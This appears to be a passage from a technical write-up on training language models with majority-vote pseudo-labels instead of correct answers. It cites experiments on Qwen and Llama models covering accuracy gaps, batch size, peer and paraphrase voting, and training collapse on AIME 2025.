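Two training runs can receive nearly the same updates at each step and still produce models that differ in accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once using majority votes as labels and once using correct answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with correct answers. The gap was much larger when they scored the majority vote over 64 responses. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes and to 84.5% after training on correct answers. Training on majority votes therefore mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently, while training on correct answers also changed which answer was most common.

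Larger batches seem unlikely to close this gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions made no clear difference after ten steps. The errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would, which may partly explain this. Across nine checkpoints, the errors at different steps had an average alignment of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct updates.

These results also cover only the beginning of training. The runs lasted 26 steps, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse the phase from about step 15, when the majority-vote model's outputs became sharply more random. Their findings are compatible with a collapse after 500 steps, because errors that are unrelated at first can later shift in the same direction, as when a model develops a habit of answering 0.

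They also did not test a peer's votes. In their closest experiment, they labelled the model's rollouts from step 20 with the starting model's majority answers. Those answers were right on 33% of questions, almost as often as the current model's 35%. Yet the resulting update contained only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes, and strayed further from the correct direction. A peer's votes also come from a different model, so they might give a weaker update for the same reason.

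A peer could add systematic errors of its own. If B rounds its answers and A doesn't, B's votes will push A towards rounding on every question where rounding changes the answer, but they won't reinforce a habit that only A has. Which effect is larger would depend on the pair, and one could measure this by applying Wilson and colleagues' method to the peer's votes.

### An unlucky sample or a wrong favourite

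Wang and colleagues distinguish labels that are wrong because of an unlucky sample from those that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, which helps to explain which failures are easy to fix. They trained a small Qwen mathematics model on the AMC competition problems with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question. More rollouts made both the pseudo-labels and the model's accuracy steadier, as one would expect if extra rollouts reduce sampling noise.

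Their own method also targets sampling noise. It trains on pairs of responses, one that matches the vote and one that doesn't, and makes more cautious updates when the vote is closely split. This can't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, its pseudo-labels were almost all wrong throughout, but its rollouts agreed more and more until they were nearly unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero. Most of the conditions under which errors cancel were missing. The model went through the same 30 problems up to 240 times, so the same errors could build up. Its batches of 24 were also small. Wilson and colleagues estimated for three models how large a batch must be before the direction that questions have in common outweighs the question-specific part, and the thresholds ranged from 37 to 66.

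Crossing the votes between a question and its paraphrase did not prevent such failures. Wang and colleagues tested five models on six sets of problems, and the paraphrase version of Co-rewarding collapsed in three of the 30 combinations, as often as ordinary majority voting. Both methods, and Wang and colleagues' own, collapsed on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, those models got only 0.8% and 0.3% of their answers to these problems right, so voting had almost no correct answers to reinforce.
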